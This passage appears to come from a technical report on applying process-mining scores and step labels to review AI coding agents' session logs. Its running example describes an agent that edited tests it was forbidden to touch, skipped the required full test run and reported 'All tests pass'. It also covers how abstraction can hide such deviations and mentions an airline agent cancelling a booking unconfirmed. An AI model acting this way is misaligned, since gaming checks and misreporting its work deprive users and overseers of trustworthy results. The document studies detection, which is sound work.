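Tax and colleagues asked whether the existing measures of precision do what people expect of them. They set out five axioms:

1. The same map and log must always give the same result.
2. If two maps both allow everything in the log, and one of them allows everything the other does and possibly more, the looser map must not have the higher precision.
3. Any map that rules something out must score higher than the flower map.
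4. Two maps that allow the same behaviour must have the same precision, however someone has drawn them.
5. Adding traces that the map allows to a log that already fits must not lower the precision.

None of the measures they examined met all five. They calculated one widely used version of the escaping-edges measure for a single three-event trace, which would be edit-test-commit in the example here, with these results:

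| Map | What it allows | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flower map | Any order | 0.33 |
| The same flower map with extra invisible steps | Any order | 0.52 |
| Stricter map | Any order, but only after an initial edit | 0.44 |

The redrawn flower map allows exactly what the original does, yet it scores higher than the original and even higher than a map stricter than both. Its invisible steps add states with little choice, which raise the average. This version of the measure uses one optimal alignment, chosen arbitrarily. Two more careful versions use all the optimal alignments or a sample of them, but neither had finished on the two flower maps after eight hours, even though the log had only three events.

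Precision can also fall when a log gains a trace that covers more of what the map allows. In another of their examples, a log of two short traces has a precision of 0.75, which falls to 0.71 when the log gains a trace that goes round an allowed loop several times. Each pass through the loop brings the trace to another point where the map allows three options but the log contains only one. Agents that repeatedly edit and test produce this kind of trace.

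Two other precision measures scored a looser map above a stricter one, which is the wrong way round. The first infers from the log which events could not have happened at each point, and counts how many of them the map allows. Its results changed slightly from run to run, and over 20 runs the looser map averaged 0.474 and the stricter one 0.464. The second compares the map and the log on small sets of activities at a time. It gave 0.6 to a map with an unlimited loop and 0.5 to the same map with the loop limited to two rounds.

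Researchers responded with more requirements and new measures. Syring and colleagues evaluated a longer list of measures against 21 propositions covering fitness, precision and generalization. The most successful new measure they describe is eigenvalue precision, by Polyvyanyy and others. It starts from the obvious definition of precision, the share of allowed traces that the log contains, but replaces the two counts with eigenvalues, which reflect how fast the number of distinct possible traces grows with their length. Eigenvalues stay finite even when the map has loops. Of the measures that can handle loops, only eigenvalue precision meets two requirements: removing unrecorded behaviour from a map must not lower its precision, and adding traces that the map forbids to the log must not change it.

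The eigenvalue measure addresses the inconsistency, but it doesn't settle what precision should mean. Syring and colleagues call the requirement about forbidden traces debatable. Tax and colleagues leave two situations open because they see no agreement on them. In one, each of two maps allows some unrecorded behaviour that the other forbids. In the other, the log doesn't fit the maps, often because someone left out rare behaviour on purpose. A consistent measure returns a number in both situations, but the axioms give no reason to prefer its ranking to another. An eigenvalue ratio is also harder to explain to a reviewer than a list of the points where the map allows unrecorded behaviour.

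Precision is therefore reasonable for comparing maps of the same log if they are made with the same software, drawn the same way and scored with the same measure. A map from one tool with a precision of 0.8 may not be any more precise than a map from another tool with a precision of 0.7.

### Fidelity or compliance

When a process map is made from the log, fitness measures the map's fidelity, meaning whether it covers everything the agent did. When the map instead sets out what the agent was permitted to do, fitness measures the agent's compliance.

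The directly-follows map made from the parser session's log has a fitness of 1 because it includes the forbidden edit to the tests. A map of what the user permitted lets the agent read, search, edit the parser, run the parser tests and view the diff in any order, and then requires a run of the full test suite followed by a commit. The optimal alignment of the session with this second map has one log move, for the edit to the tests, and one model move, for the full test run that never took place. That makes 2 deviating moves against a worst case of 12 + 2 = 14, so the fitness is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The four-event example has the same score by coincidence, and the score alone doesn't show that the agent here broke both of the user's conditions.

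A report of "fitness 1.0" should therefore state which map was used. Otherwise, readers could easily think the agent followed the procedure, when the score means only that the map omits nothing. In a mixed case, a team builds a map from past sessions and checks new ones against it, which measures whether a new session is typical. If agents have often edited tests, the map will allow it, and the next agent to do so will score perfectly.

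Precision also means different things for the two kinds of map. Low precision is a defect in a map made from the log, because the map suggests histories that never happened. A map of what is permitted will nearly always have low precision against a single session, since good instructions leave an agent some freedom it does not use. It is therefore fine that the permitted map above is close to a flower map for most of its length.

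To measure compliance, someone also has to turn the instructions into a process map. This is easy for an instruction like "run the full suite before you finish" but nearly impossible for one like "keep the change small".

### Why precision is different from truth

In process mining, a map loses precision when it allows options the agent never used, even if nothing in the map is false. This differs from precision in everyday use and in the evaluation of search engines and classifiers, where it is the share of reported items that are correct. The flower map of edit-test-commit correctly shows that the agent edited, tested and committed, but its precision is only 1/3 because it also allows other orders.

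Process-mining precision doesn't apply to an unsupported claim, such as "All tests pass" in the parser session's closing report, because the claim can be false but doesn't define a set of allowed traces. The corresponding measure for a summary is the share of its claims that the log supports, which requires checking each claim against the log.

High precision doesn't guarantee that a map is accurate either. Fitness and precision compare the map with a sequence of activity names, so if someone misnamed an event before making the map, the map will repeat the mistake and both scores can still be perfect.

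### Generalization and the single session

A map that allows exactly the recorded traces may not fit the next one. Syring and colleagues define generalization as the probability that unseen cases will fit the map. They give the example of a map that fits four traces perfectly, which is too few to be confident that the fifth will fit. If the first 100 traces all follow the same four sequences, the map is much more likely to be right, although its fitness and precision have not changed.

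One method estimates generalization from how often the process has reached each state. Suppose it has reached a state n times and w different activities have followed. A new activity is unlikely the next time if n is large and w is small, and quite likely if n and w are about equal. Process miners agree less about generalization than about the other measures. Some prefer to define it as the share of the real process's behaviour that the map allows, but outside simulations nobody has a complete description of the real process.

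A single session provides very little data for this method, because the agent reaches most states only once. Three times in the parser session, the agent reached the state that follows a parser test run, and a different activity came next each time, so n = w = 3. The log provides no evidence that a fourth test run would be followed by one of those three activities.

Generalization hardly matters to a reviewer who wants to know what happened in one session, because the map doesn't need to predict anything. It becomes important when people use the map for other sessions. If a team makes a map from ten good sessions and treats every departure from it as suspicious, they will get a false alarm whenever an agent finds a new acceptable way to do the job.

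### Scoring a model's reasoning

*Rewarding Structural Conformance* applies both measures to the reasoning that language models write out when solving mathematical problems. A second model divides each solution into steps and labels them with 20 kinds of activity, such as "apply theorem" and "check validity". The researchers do the same with a stronger teacher model's solution. They make a map from the first model's steps, align the teacher's trace with it, and combine fitness (f) and precision (p) into one score, their harmonic mean 2fp/(f + p).

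Across four models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, solutions with correct answers scored higher on average than solutions with incorrect ones. The researchers then used the score as an additional reward in training. In short training runs, the added reward improved the average result with three of four training methods, by more than ten points in one case, and slightly worsened it with the fourth.

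In the same experiment, models trained on fitness alone wrote longer chains of reasoning, since extra steps made it less likely that the map would lack something in the teacher's trace, while models trained on precision alone wrote shorter ones. Tuning a mapping tool on only one of the two scores would probably cause a similar drift, towards the flower map with fitness and towards a bare list of recorded traces with precision.

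The score measures resemblance to the teacher, not fidelity to a log or compliance with instructions. The original teacher solved 94% of the problems. The researchers replaced it with weaker models, the weakest of which solved 68%, and the trained model lost less than seven points on every benchmark. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning is informative even when the teacher's final answer is wrong. This is convenient for training but a reason for caution in review, because a trace can have the right steps in the right order and still contain a mistake in one of them.

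They also suggest using the score to measure compliance, but have not yet tested this. In a field with a fixed procedure, such as loan assessment, an expert could write the reference trace instead of a teacher model. A loan assessor that skipped one required check in a long assessment would still score close to 1, so the list of unmatched steps would have to accompany the score here too.

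## Comparing fitness and precision before and after abstraction

Process miners can test whether abstracting a log improves the map made from it by comparing the fitness and precision of maps made from the full and abstracted logs. But if they score each map against its own log, they apply two different standards. The abstracted log lacks the events that the abstraction removed, so omitting those events from the second map doesn't lower its scores.

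Suppose a map shows the nine phases of the parser session in a straight line, from the first Locate to Finish. It allows only the sequence in the phase version, so its fitness and precision are both 1. The map shows the forbidden edit to the tests only as the third Patch, but this lowers neither score.

### Why precision shifts with the set of activities

The problem is easiest to see when people delete activities outright. In *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs*, Tax, Sidorova and van der Aalst (2017) studied "chaotic activities", which can happen at any point in a process. Their example is a customer who phones while a company is handling a compensation claim. Adding such calls to a log of six traces turned a simple map into a complex one that allowed far too much behavior, because a call between two steps hides that one normally follows the other. An agent's rereading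 of its notes at odd moments would probably have the same effect.

Deleting these activities makes the map clearer but makes precision hard to interpret. Tax and colleagues give two reasons why precision is likely to rise whichever activities one deletes. Precision depends on how many activities the map allows at each point, and a map with fewer activities can allow fewer. The filtered log also contains less varied behaviour, so an algorithm can more easily find a tight map. They conclude that precision scores are not comparable between logs that have lost different numbers of activities.

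The flower map shows the first reason in isolation. Its precision is 1/9 for the nine activities of the parser session and 1/4 for the four phases. The score more than doubles, although neither version restricts the order of activities or phases.

Merging events can also lower precision without adding any choices to the map. The directly-follows map of the phases allows three continuations after Validate and one everywhere else. Its average precision over the nine steps is (6 × 1 + 3 × 1/3)/9, or 0.78, compared with 0.83 for the map of the twelve events. Both maps offer a choice at the same three moments, after each test run. The phase map scores lower because it has fewer steps without a choice, and those steps raise the average.

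A map can lose most of a process's activities and still get a perfect F-score, the harmonic mean of fitness and precision. Tax and colleagues simulated 25 traces of a process with 12 activities, inserted one more activity at random positions, and then deleted activities one at a time. Deleting the rarest first, which is the usual practice, removed nine of the 12 genuine activities before the random one. Their own method removed the random activity first. The resulting maps, one with three genuine activities and the other with all 12, both had perfect F-scores because each was scored against its own filtered log.

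Their method deletes the activity whose neighbours are least predictable, as measured by the entropy of what comes directly before and after it. This works well for phone calls but could be harmful in a review. In the parser session, "run parser tests" has the highest entropy, about 2.5 bits, because something different follows it each time, so the basic version would delete it first. The map of the remaining nine events has fitness 1 and precision 0.89, up from 0.83, but a reader can no longer see that the tests failed twice before the agent edited them.

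As an alternative to precision, Tax and colleagues measure the average number of activities the map allows next while a program replays the log. On the simulated log, this number returned to 1.5, its value for the clean process, once their method had deleted as many activities as they had inserted. The number is a useful check on how loose a map is, but it also falls when the vocabulary shrinks, from 9 to 4 for the two flower maps, and it doesn't show which events were removed.

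### Expanding the map and scoring it on the original log

A better remedy is to translate the abstract map back into the original activities and score it against the original log. Mannhardt and Tax (2017), in *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models*, did this for a method that finds its own abstract steps. The method searches the log for local process models, which are small, frequent patterns of typically up to five activities. It replaces each occurrence of a pattern with one coarse event, leaves unmatched events as they are, and builds a map from the result. It then replaces each coarse step in the map with the full pattern.

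They report the scores for one map in detail. It comes from the BPI13 log of closed problems, part of a 2013 process-mining challenge.

| BPI13 closed problems | Fitness | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map without abstraction | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Expanded map after abstraction | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

After abstraction, the map excludes much more behaviour that never happened, but it fails to reproduce more of what did happen. The penalty for mismatches, as a share of the worst case, rose from 16% to 35%. The F-score improved because it weights fitness and precision equally. Trading fitness for precision may be reasonable for a manager who wants to see the normal course of a process, but it is probably a bad choice for someone looking for deviations, because a deviation is likely to be among the events that the map no longer covers. Abstraction could improve the F-score on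 three of the five logs that Mannhardt and Tax tried.

For the parser session, expanding the directly-follows map of the phases requires a decision about what each phase stands for. Suppose that Locate becomes either "read issue, search code, read parser" or "read parser tests", that Validate becomes "run parser tests", and that Finish becomes "view diff, commit". For Patch, there are two plausible choices:

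- If Patch can be an edit to either the parser or the tests, the expanded map reproduces all twelve events and has a fitness of 1. Its precision is only 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the map made directly from the events, partly because it allows a test edit at every Patch step.
- If Patch can only be an edit to the parser, event 9 has no match. The cheapest alignment has two mismatched moves against a worst case of 17, so the fitness is 0.88.

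In both cases the hidden edit lowers a score, but it did not when the phase version was the standard. The same check works for deleted activities. Against the original log, the map without test runs has three unmatched events and a worst case of 19, so its fitness is 0.84 instead of 1.

However, the expanded score applies to the abstract map together with the rules for expanding it, and a reviewer may have only the map. A program's ability to expand the word Patch correctly doesn't help someone who sees only that word.

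### A benchmark that adds complexity

Abstraction is meant to make a map easier to read, so an evaluation should also test whether the map became simpler. In *Unsupervised Event Abstraction in a Process Mining Context*, Van Houdt, Depaire and Martin (2021) measured fitness, precision and simplicity on six public logs, including records of traffic fines, hospital billing and sepsis cases. The logs ranged from about 15,000 to 1.1 million events.

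They compared the local process models described above with COBPAM, a later method designed to find less redundant patterns. They combined each with two algorithms for making the map, Split Miner and Inductive Miner. In every case they abstracted the log with the three best patterns. They measured fitness and precision on the expanded map and the original log, but complexity on the abstract map, because that is the map people read.

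| Patterns and algorithm | Average change in fitness | Logs with better fitness | Average change in precision | Logs with better precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local process models, Split Miner | −23.9% | 0 of 6 | +0.7% | 4 of 6 |
| COBPAM, Split Miner | −32.0% | 0 of 6 | −4.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Local process models, Inductive Miner | −13.0% | 1 of 6 | −34.3% | 1 of 4 |
| COBPAM, Inductive Miner | −22.9% | 0 of 6 | −26.0% | 1 of 6 |

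Fitness improved in only one of 24 comparisons, and the fall in fitness was statistically significant in every combination except local process models with Inductive Miner. The small average gain in precision in the first row was not significant. The maps didn't become reliably simpler. Of ten complexity metrics, six did not improve on average with any combination, and the other four improved with some combinations and worsened with others. Depth, one of these four, fell by 36% with COBPAM and Split Miner but rose by 33% with local process models and Inductive Miner.

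Van Houdt and colleagues suspect that overlapping patterns caused much of the damage. If two patterns contain the same activity, the expanded map contains it twice and may require it twice, although it happened only once in the log. They also fixed the number of patterns at three, whereas Mannhardt and Tax had found that the best number varied from log to log. The results are therefore evidence only against this way of abstracting, with these settings.

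Six logs are also too few for firm conclusions. Van Houdt, de Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical evaluation of unsupervised event log abstraction techniques in process mining*, compared techniques on 400 logs. They found that abstraction lowers fitness and raises precision, as in the BPI13 example, and that any reduction in complexity depends heavily on the technique. Smaller samples of their own results led to contradictory conclusions. Their logs were synthetic, generated by a simulation tool, so the changes in fitness and precision may be larger or smaller for agents' traces.

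### Merging activities with similar neighbours

Some abstraction methods merge activities that occur in similar surroundings. In *An Activity Instance Based Hierarchical Framework for Event Abstraction*, Li, van Zelst and van der Aalst use the earth mover's distance to decide whether the surroundings are similar enough. If you picture two probability distributions as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

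Here each pile shows how often various activities come before, or after, a given one. If all different neighbours count as equally far apart, only the amount of earth matters:

distance(a, b) = Σₓ max(Pₐ(x) − P_b(x), 0)

Pₐ(x) is the probability that x is the neighbour of a. The distance is the same quantity as the total variation distance between two sets of verdicts. The definition printed in the paper assigns 0 to different neighbours and 1 to identical ones, but the merging rule makes sense only if those values are swapped. The method subtracts the distance from 1 to get a similarity, averages the similarities for the neighbours before and after, and merges two activities if the average exceeds a threshold.

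In the parser session, a test run always follows "edit parser" and also follows "edit parser tests", so the distance between what comes after them is 0. What comes before them has nothing in common, so that distance is 1. The average similarity is 0.5, which is above the 0.25 threshold in the paper's worked example, so the permitted edit and the forbidden one would count as similar enough to merge. The method compares where activities occur in the process, regardless of whether the user allowed them.

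The framework can repeat the merging to produce several levels of abstraction. For evaluation, Li and colleagues flatten each abstract map, which means replacing every coarse step with a small map of the events behind it until only original activities remain. They averaged the scores over many settings, with level 0 as the map without abstraction:

| Log | Level | Fitness | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
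| BPI13 closed problems | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| | 1 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| | 3 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis cases | 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| | 1 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| | 3 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The F-score for sepsis at level 0 is lower than both fitness and precision because each column is averaged separately over the settings. Li and colleagues conclude that abstraction makes maps easier to interpret without compromising their quality. That is hard to accept for the BPI13 log, where average fitness fell from 0.97 to 0.69. They acknowledge that, on this log, the gain in precision did not make up for the loss of fitness.

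Mannhardt and Tax used the same log and found that abstraction improved the F-score. The two studies started from very different maps, with fitness and precision of 0.84 and 0.53 in one and 0.97 and 0.80 in the other. They also used different algorithms and computed the scores differently. Whether abstraction appears to help can therefore depend on how good the first map was.

The results also confirm that people measure fitness on a different map from the one they read. At level 1 for BPI13, the fitness of 0.69 is for the flattened map, which scored only 0.64 for simplicity, compared with 0.94 for the abstract map.

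### Abstracting the map and the log together

One can also make a detailed map first and then simplify the map instead of the log. The simplified map then has no log at the same level of detail, so nobody can check it against recorded behaviour or count how often each path occurred. Benzin, Park and Rinderle-Ma (2025), in *Synchronizing Process Model and Event Abstraction for Grounded Process Intelligence (Extended Version)*, reviewed 19 recent techniques for simplifying maps and found none that also abstracted the log to match.

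They propose a matching log abstraction for one such technique and prove that two routes lead to the same place:

discover(abstract_log(L)) ≅ abstract_map(discover(L))

The left side abstracts the log L and then makes a map. The right side makes a map from the full log and then abstracts the map. The symbol ≅ means the two maps are identical except for the order of branches where order has no meaning, as with alternatives.

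The proof is for Inductive Miner and holds only if no activity appears in more than one place in the map and every loop repeats a single activity. An agent that alternates between editing and testing is in a loop of two activities, so the guarantee doesn't cover the parser session or most other coding sessions.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the maps and doesn't ensure that the abstract log keeps every event. The method first replaces groups of events with coarse ones, then drops a coarse event if the abstract map shows it as an alternative to something else in the trace. In the paper's example, an adviser on company sales receives a proposal, checks the buyer's website, notifies the client, rejects the proposal and archives it. The abstract trace contains only the receipt, the rejection and the archiving.

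The method then reorders events so that the log contains every order the abstract map needs. In the same example, 45 traces become identical after the first step. The method leaves 15 unchanged and reorders the other 30. Benzin and colleagues note that moving events makes their timestamps wrong, and that analysts should repair the timestamps or flag them as artificial.

A log made this way has a fitness of 1 on the abstract map because the method has removed or moved whatever did not fit, so the score is not evidence that the map is faithful to the original log. The method is useful for simulations and forecasts, which need a log at the same level of abstraction as the map. But because it may have changed the order of events, the log is not a reliable way to check whether an agent asked for approval before or after it acted.

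### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison scores both maps against the same original log, with every event kept in its recorded order. Both maps have to use the original activity names, so the abstract one needs expanding first. The algorithm that makes the maps, its setting for ignoring rare behaviour, and the software that computes the scores should all stay the same, because a change in any of them could look like an effect of abstraction.

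The rules for expanding a step also must be written before anyone looks at the session. If someone writes the rule for Patch after seeing event 9, they will probably allow edits to tests, and the fitness will be 1. A rule written beforehand from the user's instructions would allow only edits to the parser and give a fitness of 0.88.

The comparison should report fitness and precision separately, because an F-score can rise while the map covers fewer of the recorded events. It should also give results for each log as well as the average, since Van Houdt and colleagues found that different samples supported opposite conclusions. Complexity should be measured on the abstract map that people will read. For review, the comparison should also list the original events that the expanded map fails to match, so that a person can check whether they include an edit to the tests.

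## Step labels: whether each abstract step names what happened

Scoring an expanded map against the original log reveals the forbidden edit only if the edit is labeled correctly in the log. Labeling an event is a measurement, so its error rate can be estimated.

Labels can fail in three ways. A label can be wrong, like "edit parser" for event 9. It can be true but too broad, like Patch, which covers both the permitted edits and the forbidden one. The boundaries between steps can also be misplaced, so that one step combines several activities or one activity is split into several steps. For example, an agent can rewrite a test file and run it in a single shell command. A program that names only the last part of the command records "run tests" and leaves out the edit. Differences in log format can also cause one activity to be split. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026)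 notes that the coding agent Claude Code may spread one response over several log entries, while another agent, OpenCode, stores comparable information in one place.

### Accuracy and agreement

The simplest check is label accuracy. People label a sample of events, and the accuracy is the share on which the program's label matches theirs. In this invented example, a person and a program have labelled the same 100 events:

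| Person's label | Program: read | Program: edit source | Program: edit tests | Program: run tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Edit source | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Edit tests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Run tests | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 22 | 0 | 28 | 100 |

They agree on 47 + 20 + 0 + 25 = 92 events, so the accuracy is 0.92. Some of this agreement could be luck, since a program that called every event a read would still score 0.50. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

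κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both had labelled at random but kept their own totals. For this table, p_e = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.37, so κ is 0.87. The program that labels every step a read has a κ of 0.

The program missed both edits to the tests but still reached a high κ of 0.87, because two events in a hundred hardly affect κ. For review, a check of the labels should therefore also report, for each label that could reveal a deviation, the share of cases the program found, which here is 0 of 2. A random sample contains few such cases. At this rate, a sample of 500 events would include about ten edits to tests, and even if the program labelled all ten correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as a quarter (at 95% confidence). It is better to search for these events and have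 people label as many as possible.

Broader labels improve both scores. Merging the two kinds of edit raises accuracy to 0.94 and κ to 0.90 because calling a test edit a source edit no longer counts as a mistake, but the reader still can't tell which kind of edit the agent made.

Annotators can also agree on a label that misses what happened, because they usually follow the same instructions. If the instructions classify any edit to a test file after a patch as validation, two careful annotators will agree on event 9, and neither label will show that the agent changed the tests.

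Step boundaries need a separate check. One can record whether the person and the program each start a new step at every gap between neighbouring events, then calculate accuracy or κ over the gaps.

### The same command in different phases

Many commands have no fixed purpose. In *Graphectory Viewer*, an agent ran the same script both to locate a bug and to check its fix. Liu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in file editors and in commands such as "cat", which normally displays a file but can also write one.

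Their system, Graphectory, turns a session into a graph and labels each action with a phase. The two annotators and the model behind its rules, GPT-5, worked independently, the annotators from manuals and tool documentation. Where the three disagreed, the two people settled the matter after considering the model's reasoning. The resulting rules depend on whether the command concerns a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything:

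| Command | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Patch | Patch |
| Edit a test file | Locate | Validate |
| Read or search source files | Locate | Locate |
| Read or search test files | Locate | Validate |
| Run Python or the tests | Locate | Validate |

Once the rules are written, they run without a model, so the same log always gets the same labels. For the first ten events of the parser session, they produce L₃PV₂PV₃. The forbidden edit is now in the middle of V₃, between a failed test run and a passed one, so the string suggests that the agent finished with three careful checks.

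Event 6 also becomes Validate instead of Locate. Graphectory merges events 5 and 6 into one step and events 8 to 10 into another, so its step boundaries differ from those of the original phases at three of the nine gaps between events.

The order of events does not always show an agent's purpose. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent edits some code, rereads it to look for remaining bugs, and then reruns its reproduction script. The rules label the rereading as localization, although the agent was checking its own patch. The annotators classified kinds of command rather than individual events in sessions, and the description of the procedure gives no agreement rate. Even if it did, that rate would not measure how often the finished rules match the judgement of a person who reads a whole session.

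### Adding outcomes and targets

Including an action's result can make a broad label more specific. *Beyond Resolution Rates* does this for both edits and tests, assigning its 13 symbols by applying text-matching rules to the action and the reply. The symbols distinguish clean edits from edits that cause syntax or import errors, and one symbol marks repeat edits to the same file.

In the parser session, event 7 gets that symbol because the agent had edited the parser before. Event 9 gets the symbol for a clean first edit. An attentive reader could work out that the tests failed, the agent edited a file it had not touched, and the tests then passed. But source files and test files share the same symbols, so the reader could not tell that this file contained the tests.

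*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also records context. The study covered 43 agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and workflow, and used 45 parsers to read their different log formats. Its rules match each action against 184 patterns and assign it to one of six categories: exploration, modification, test, navigation, utility or unknown. Some analyses also include whether the previous turn produced an error and whether the action came in the first, middle or last third of the session. Event 9 would be labelled a modification after an error, in the last third, and so would a permitted edit to the parser at the same point.

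Recording the target of each action solves this problem. TraceProbe, the system of Shu and colleagues, assigns each action one of nine types, such as file read, file write, search or command. It records the target separately, such as a file path or search query, and adds a label for the effect. Event 9 would be a file write to the parser tests with the effect "survived", meaning that the edit was still there at the end. Readers can see the forbidden edit from the path, so no one has to anticipate the user's rule with a special label. Shu and colleagues state that these labels, including "survived", do not show whether an action was correct.

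TraceProbe can also use GPT-5.4 to choose a finer tag from a fixed list. The list separates "implement tests" from "implement runtime logic", which would help with event 9, but "implement tests" covers both writing a new test and weakening an old one. Shu and colleagues keep these tags out of their main results because another model or prompt might produce different ones.

### Vocabularies written by a model

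Fixed rules can label a coding agent's steps because its logs contain commands and file paths. Conversations have neither, so *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* uses a model to choose the vocabulary and assign the labels. An ordinary algorithm then builds the graph from the labels. For an airline agent, the graph has 46 activities, with names such as "request confirmation" and "confirm completion".

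A model that chooses both the vocabulary and the labels can make all three kinds of mistake at once. It may give one activity two names because the agent's wording varied, which splits a node. It may also merge two activities that a reviewer needs to distinguish. In one test, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. A graph shows this error only if asking to cancel and reporting a cancellation have different labels.

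Even a correct label can be too broad. A retail agent told a customer the price difference was $7.01 when it was $8.01. The label "state price difference" would be accurate but would not show the error. The labels also describe only what the agent wrote in the chat, since the tester cannot see its tool calls. If the agent reports a refund that it never made, "confirm refund" correctly describes the message even though no refund was made.

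The researchers had a different model and an expert judge which documented functions a set of 26 tests covered. The model's choices had an overlap of 0.94 with the expert's, where 1 means identical sets. This supports using the model to score tests but is no evidence that the activity labels are correct. There is some indirect evidence that the labels are useful, since tests aimed at the graph's nodes covered between 0.6 and 9.6 more distinct checks per agent, on average, than tests written from the conversations alone. But a graph can be a useful source of test ideas even if many of its labels are wrong.

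### What people checked

| System | What rules decide | What a model decides | Comparison with people | Label for event 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphectory (Liu and colleagues) | Phase of each action | One of three initial opinions on each kind of command | Two people settled disagreements about kinds of command | Validate |
| TraceProbe (Shu and colleagues) | Action, target and effect | Optional finer tags | None reported | File write, parser tests, survived |
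| 13 symbols (*Beyond Resolution Rates*) | Action and outcome | Nothing | None reported | Clean edit |
| Six categories (Ma and colleagues) | Action, and whether it caused an error | Nothing | κ above 0.85 on 500 turns | Modification |
| Conversation graph (*Mining Workflow Graphs*) | Construction of the graph | Vocabulary and every label | None reported for the labels | Does not apply |

Only Ma and colleagues report κ for their labels. The 500 turns came from five of the 43 frameworks, and κ was calculated over all the categories together, so it could be high even if a rare label is usually wrong, as in the invented table. They also compared the parsers' output with the raw logs for a 1% sample from every combination of framework and model, and corrected the discrepancies.

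*Beyond Resolution Rates* cites 18 failures among 9,374 sessions as a sign that classification errors are minor. This figure appears to count sessions that the program could not process. A program can process every session and still mislabel events, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Most of these systems use fixed rules, which make labels repeatable but not necessarily accurate, since a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time.

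### One pattern, opposite meanings

People often treat a labelled pattern as a sign of good or bad work. Ma and colleagues tested whether such signs carry over from one agent to another, using 64,380 attempts to fix real software bugs by 126 combinations of framework and model. Sessions with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48. Testing after modifying code was also associated with success in some combinations and with failure in others.

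They attribute this to differences in how frameworks organize work. A long series of actions after an error may mean that an agent is lost if it normally explores for a long time, but the same series may be persistent repair if the agent works in a tight loop of edits and tests.

An almost even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would produce one if errors had no real relation to success. Ma and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of the variation between combinations exceeds sampling noise. The label may also be partly responsible for the split, because their error rate pools 15 types of error, including failed tests and syntax errors. An agent that deliberately makes a test fail to reproduce a bug has done something useful, whereas a syntax error is usually a mistake.

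A correlation can also mislead when its sign is consistent. Shorter sessions were associated with success in at least 88% of the combinations. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found the same pattern for all 19 of its agents, but the direction reversed when it compared different agents on the same task, with successful sessions averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long sessions look worse than they are when tasks are mixed.

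Whether a behavior is associated with success or failure also depends on the benchmark. Shu and colleagues found that sessions with no recognized check near the end were slightly more common among successful sessions on one set of tasks and among failed sessions on a harder set. A label that describes the action, such as "ten reads without an edit", is therefore safer for a reviewer than an evaluative one, such as "stuck".

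### Relabelling the parser session

The parser session needs only modest changes to its labels. This version keeps the nine steps of the original phase sequence but names the target and, for test runs, the outcome:

| Events | Phase label | Label with target and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Locate | Locate |
| 4 | Patch | Edit parser |
| 5 | Validate | Parser tests fail |
| 6 | Locate | Read parser tests |
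| 7 | Patch | Edit parser |
| 8 | Validate | Parser tests fail |
| 9 | Patch | Edit parser tests |
| 10 | Validate | Parser tests pass |
| 11–12 | Finish | Finish |

The new sequence adds twelve words but no steps. It now shows that the agent made the forbidden edit between a failed run and a passing one. The word "parser" matters in the test results because "tests pass" alone could lead a reader to think the agent had run the full suite.

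The missing full run has no event to label, so the user's conditions have to appear next to the steps, with their counts:

| Instruction | Count in the log | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Do not edit the tests | 1 edit | 9 |
| Run the full suite before finishing | 0 runs | None |

The zero is reliable only if the program would have recognized a full test run. Projects use many different commands to start their tests, and a rule that covers only some of them will report that an agent skipped a step it carried out.

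The published counts show signs of this problem. About 38% of the sessions that Shu and colleagues analysed had a recognized check near the end, but only about 3% ever reached the milestone "first passing validation command". Agents in that study fixed between 64% and 78% of the bugs, so it seems unlikely that nearly all their checks failed. Unless the milestone has some further condition, its rule probably misses many passing checks. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, one agent solved 78% of its tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. The researchers suggest that its model writes correct patches without needing tests. The rules may instead have failed to recognize how this agent runs tests. Reading a few of its sessions could show whether this happened.

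A count of zero should therefore come with the number of commands the program could not classify. Ma and colleagues found a median of 0.4% unknown actions, but the figure for one agent was 65%, so a zero for that agent would mean very little. In the parser session, every event has a label and all three test runs name the parser tests, so a reviewer can accept that the agent never ran the full suite.

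## Written summaries: omitted actions and unsupported claims

The closing report of the parser session has no nodes, arrows or labels to compare with the log. Anyone who wants to check it must first work out what it claims, then look for each claim in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for thousands of real coding sessions, in four steps:

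1. Split the report into claims that each assert one thing.
2. Give each claim a type. An action claim asserts that the agent did something ("Committed"), an outcome claim asserts a result ("All tests pass"), and a non-action claim asserts that the agent left something alone ("I did not modify the config").
3. Match each claim to the log entry it refers to, if there is one.
4. Judge whether the log supports the claim.

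A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the summaries into claims and assigned each claim a type. Rules then matched some of the claims to log entries. If a claim names a file or command, the rule picks the first log entry whose target contains that name. A non-action claim counts as supported if no entry touches the named target. A model judged the claims that the rules could not place, which made up 53% of all verdicts.

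The matching rule ignores what the agent did to a file. If the parser report had said "Edited parser.py", the rule would have picked event 3, in which the agent only read the parser. The number of matched events would still be right, but the list of omitted events would be wrong.

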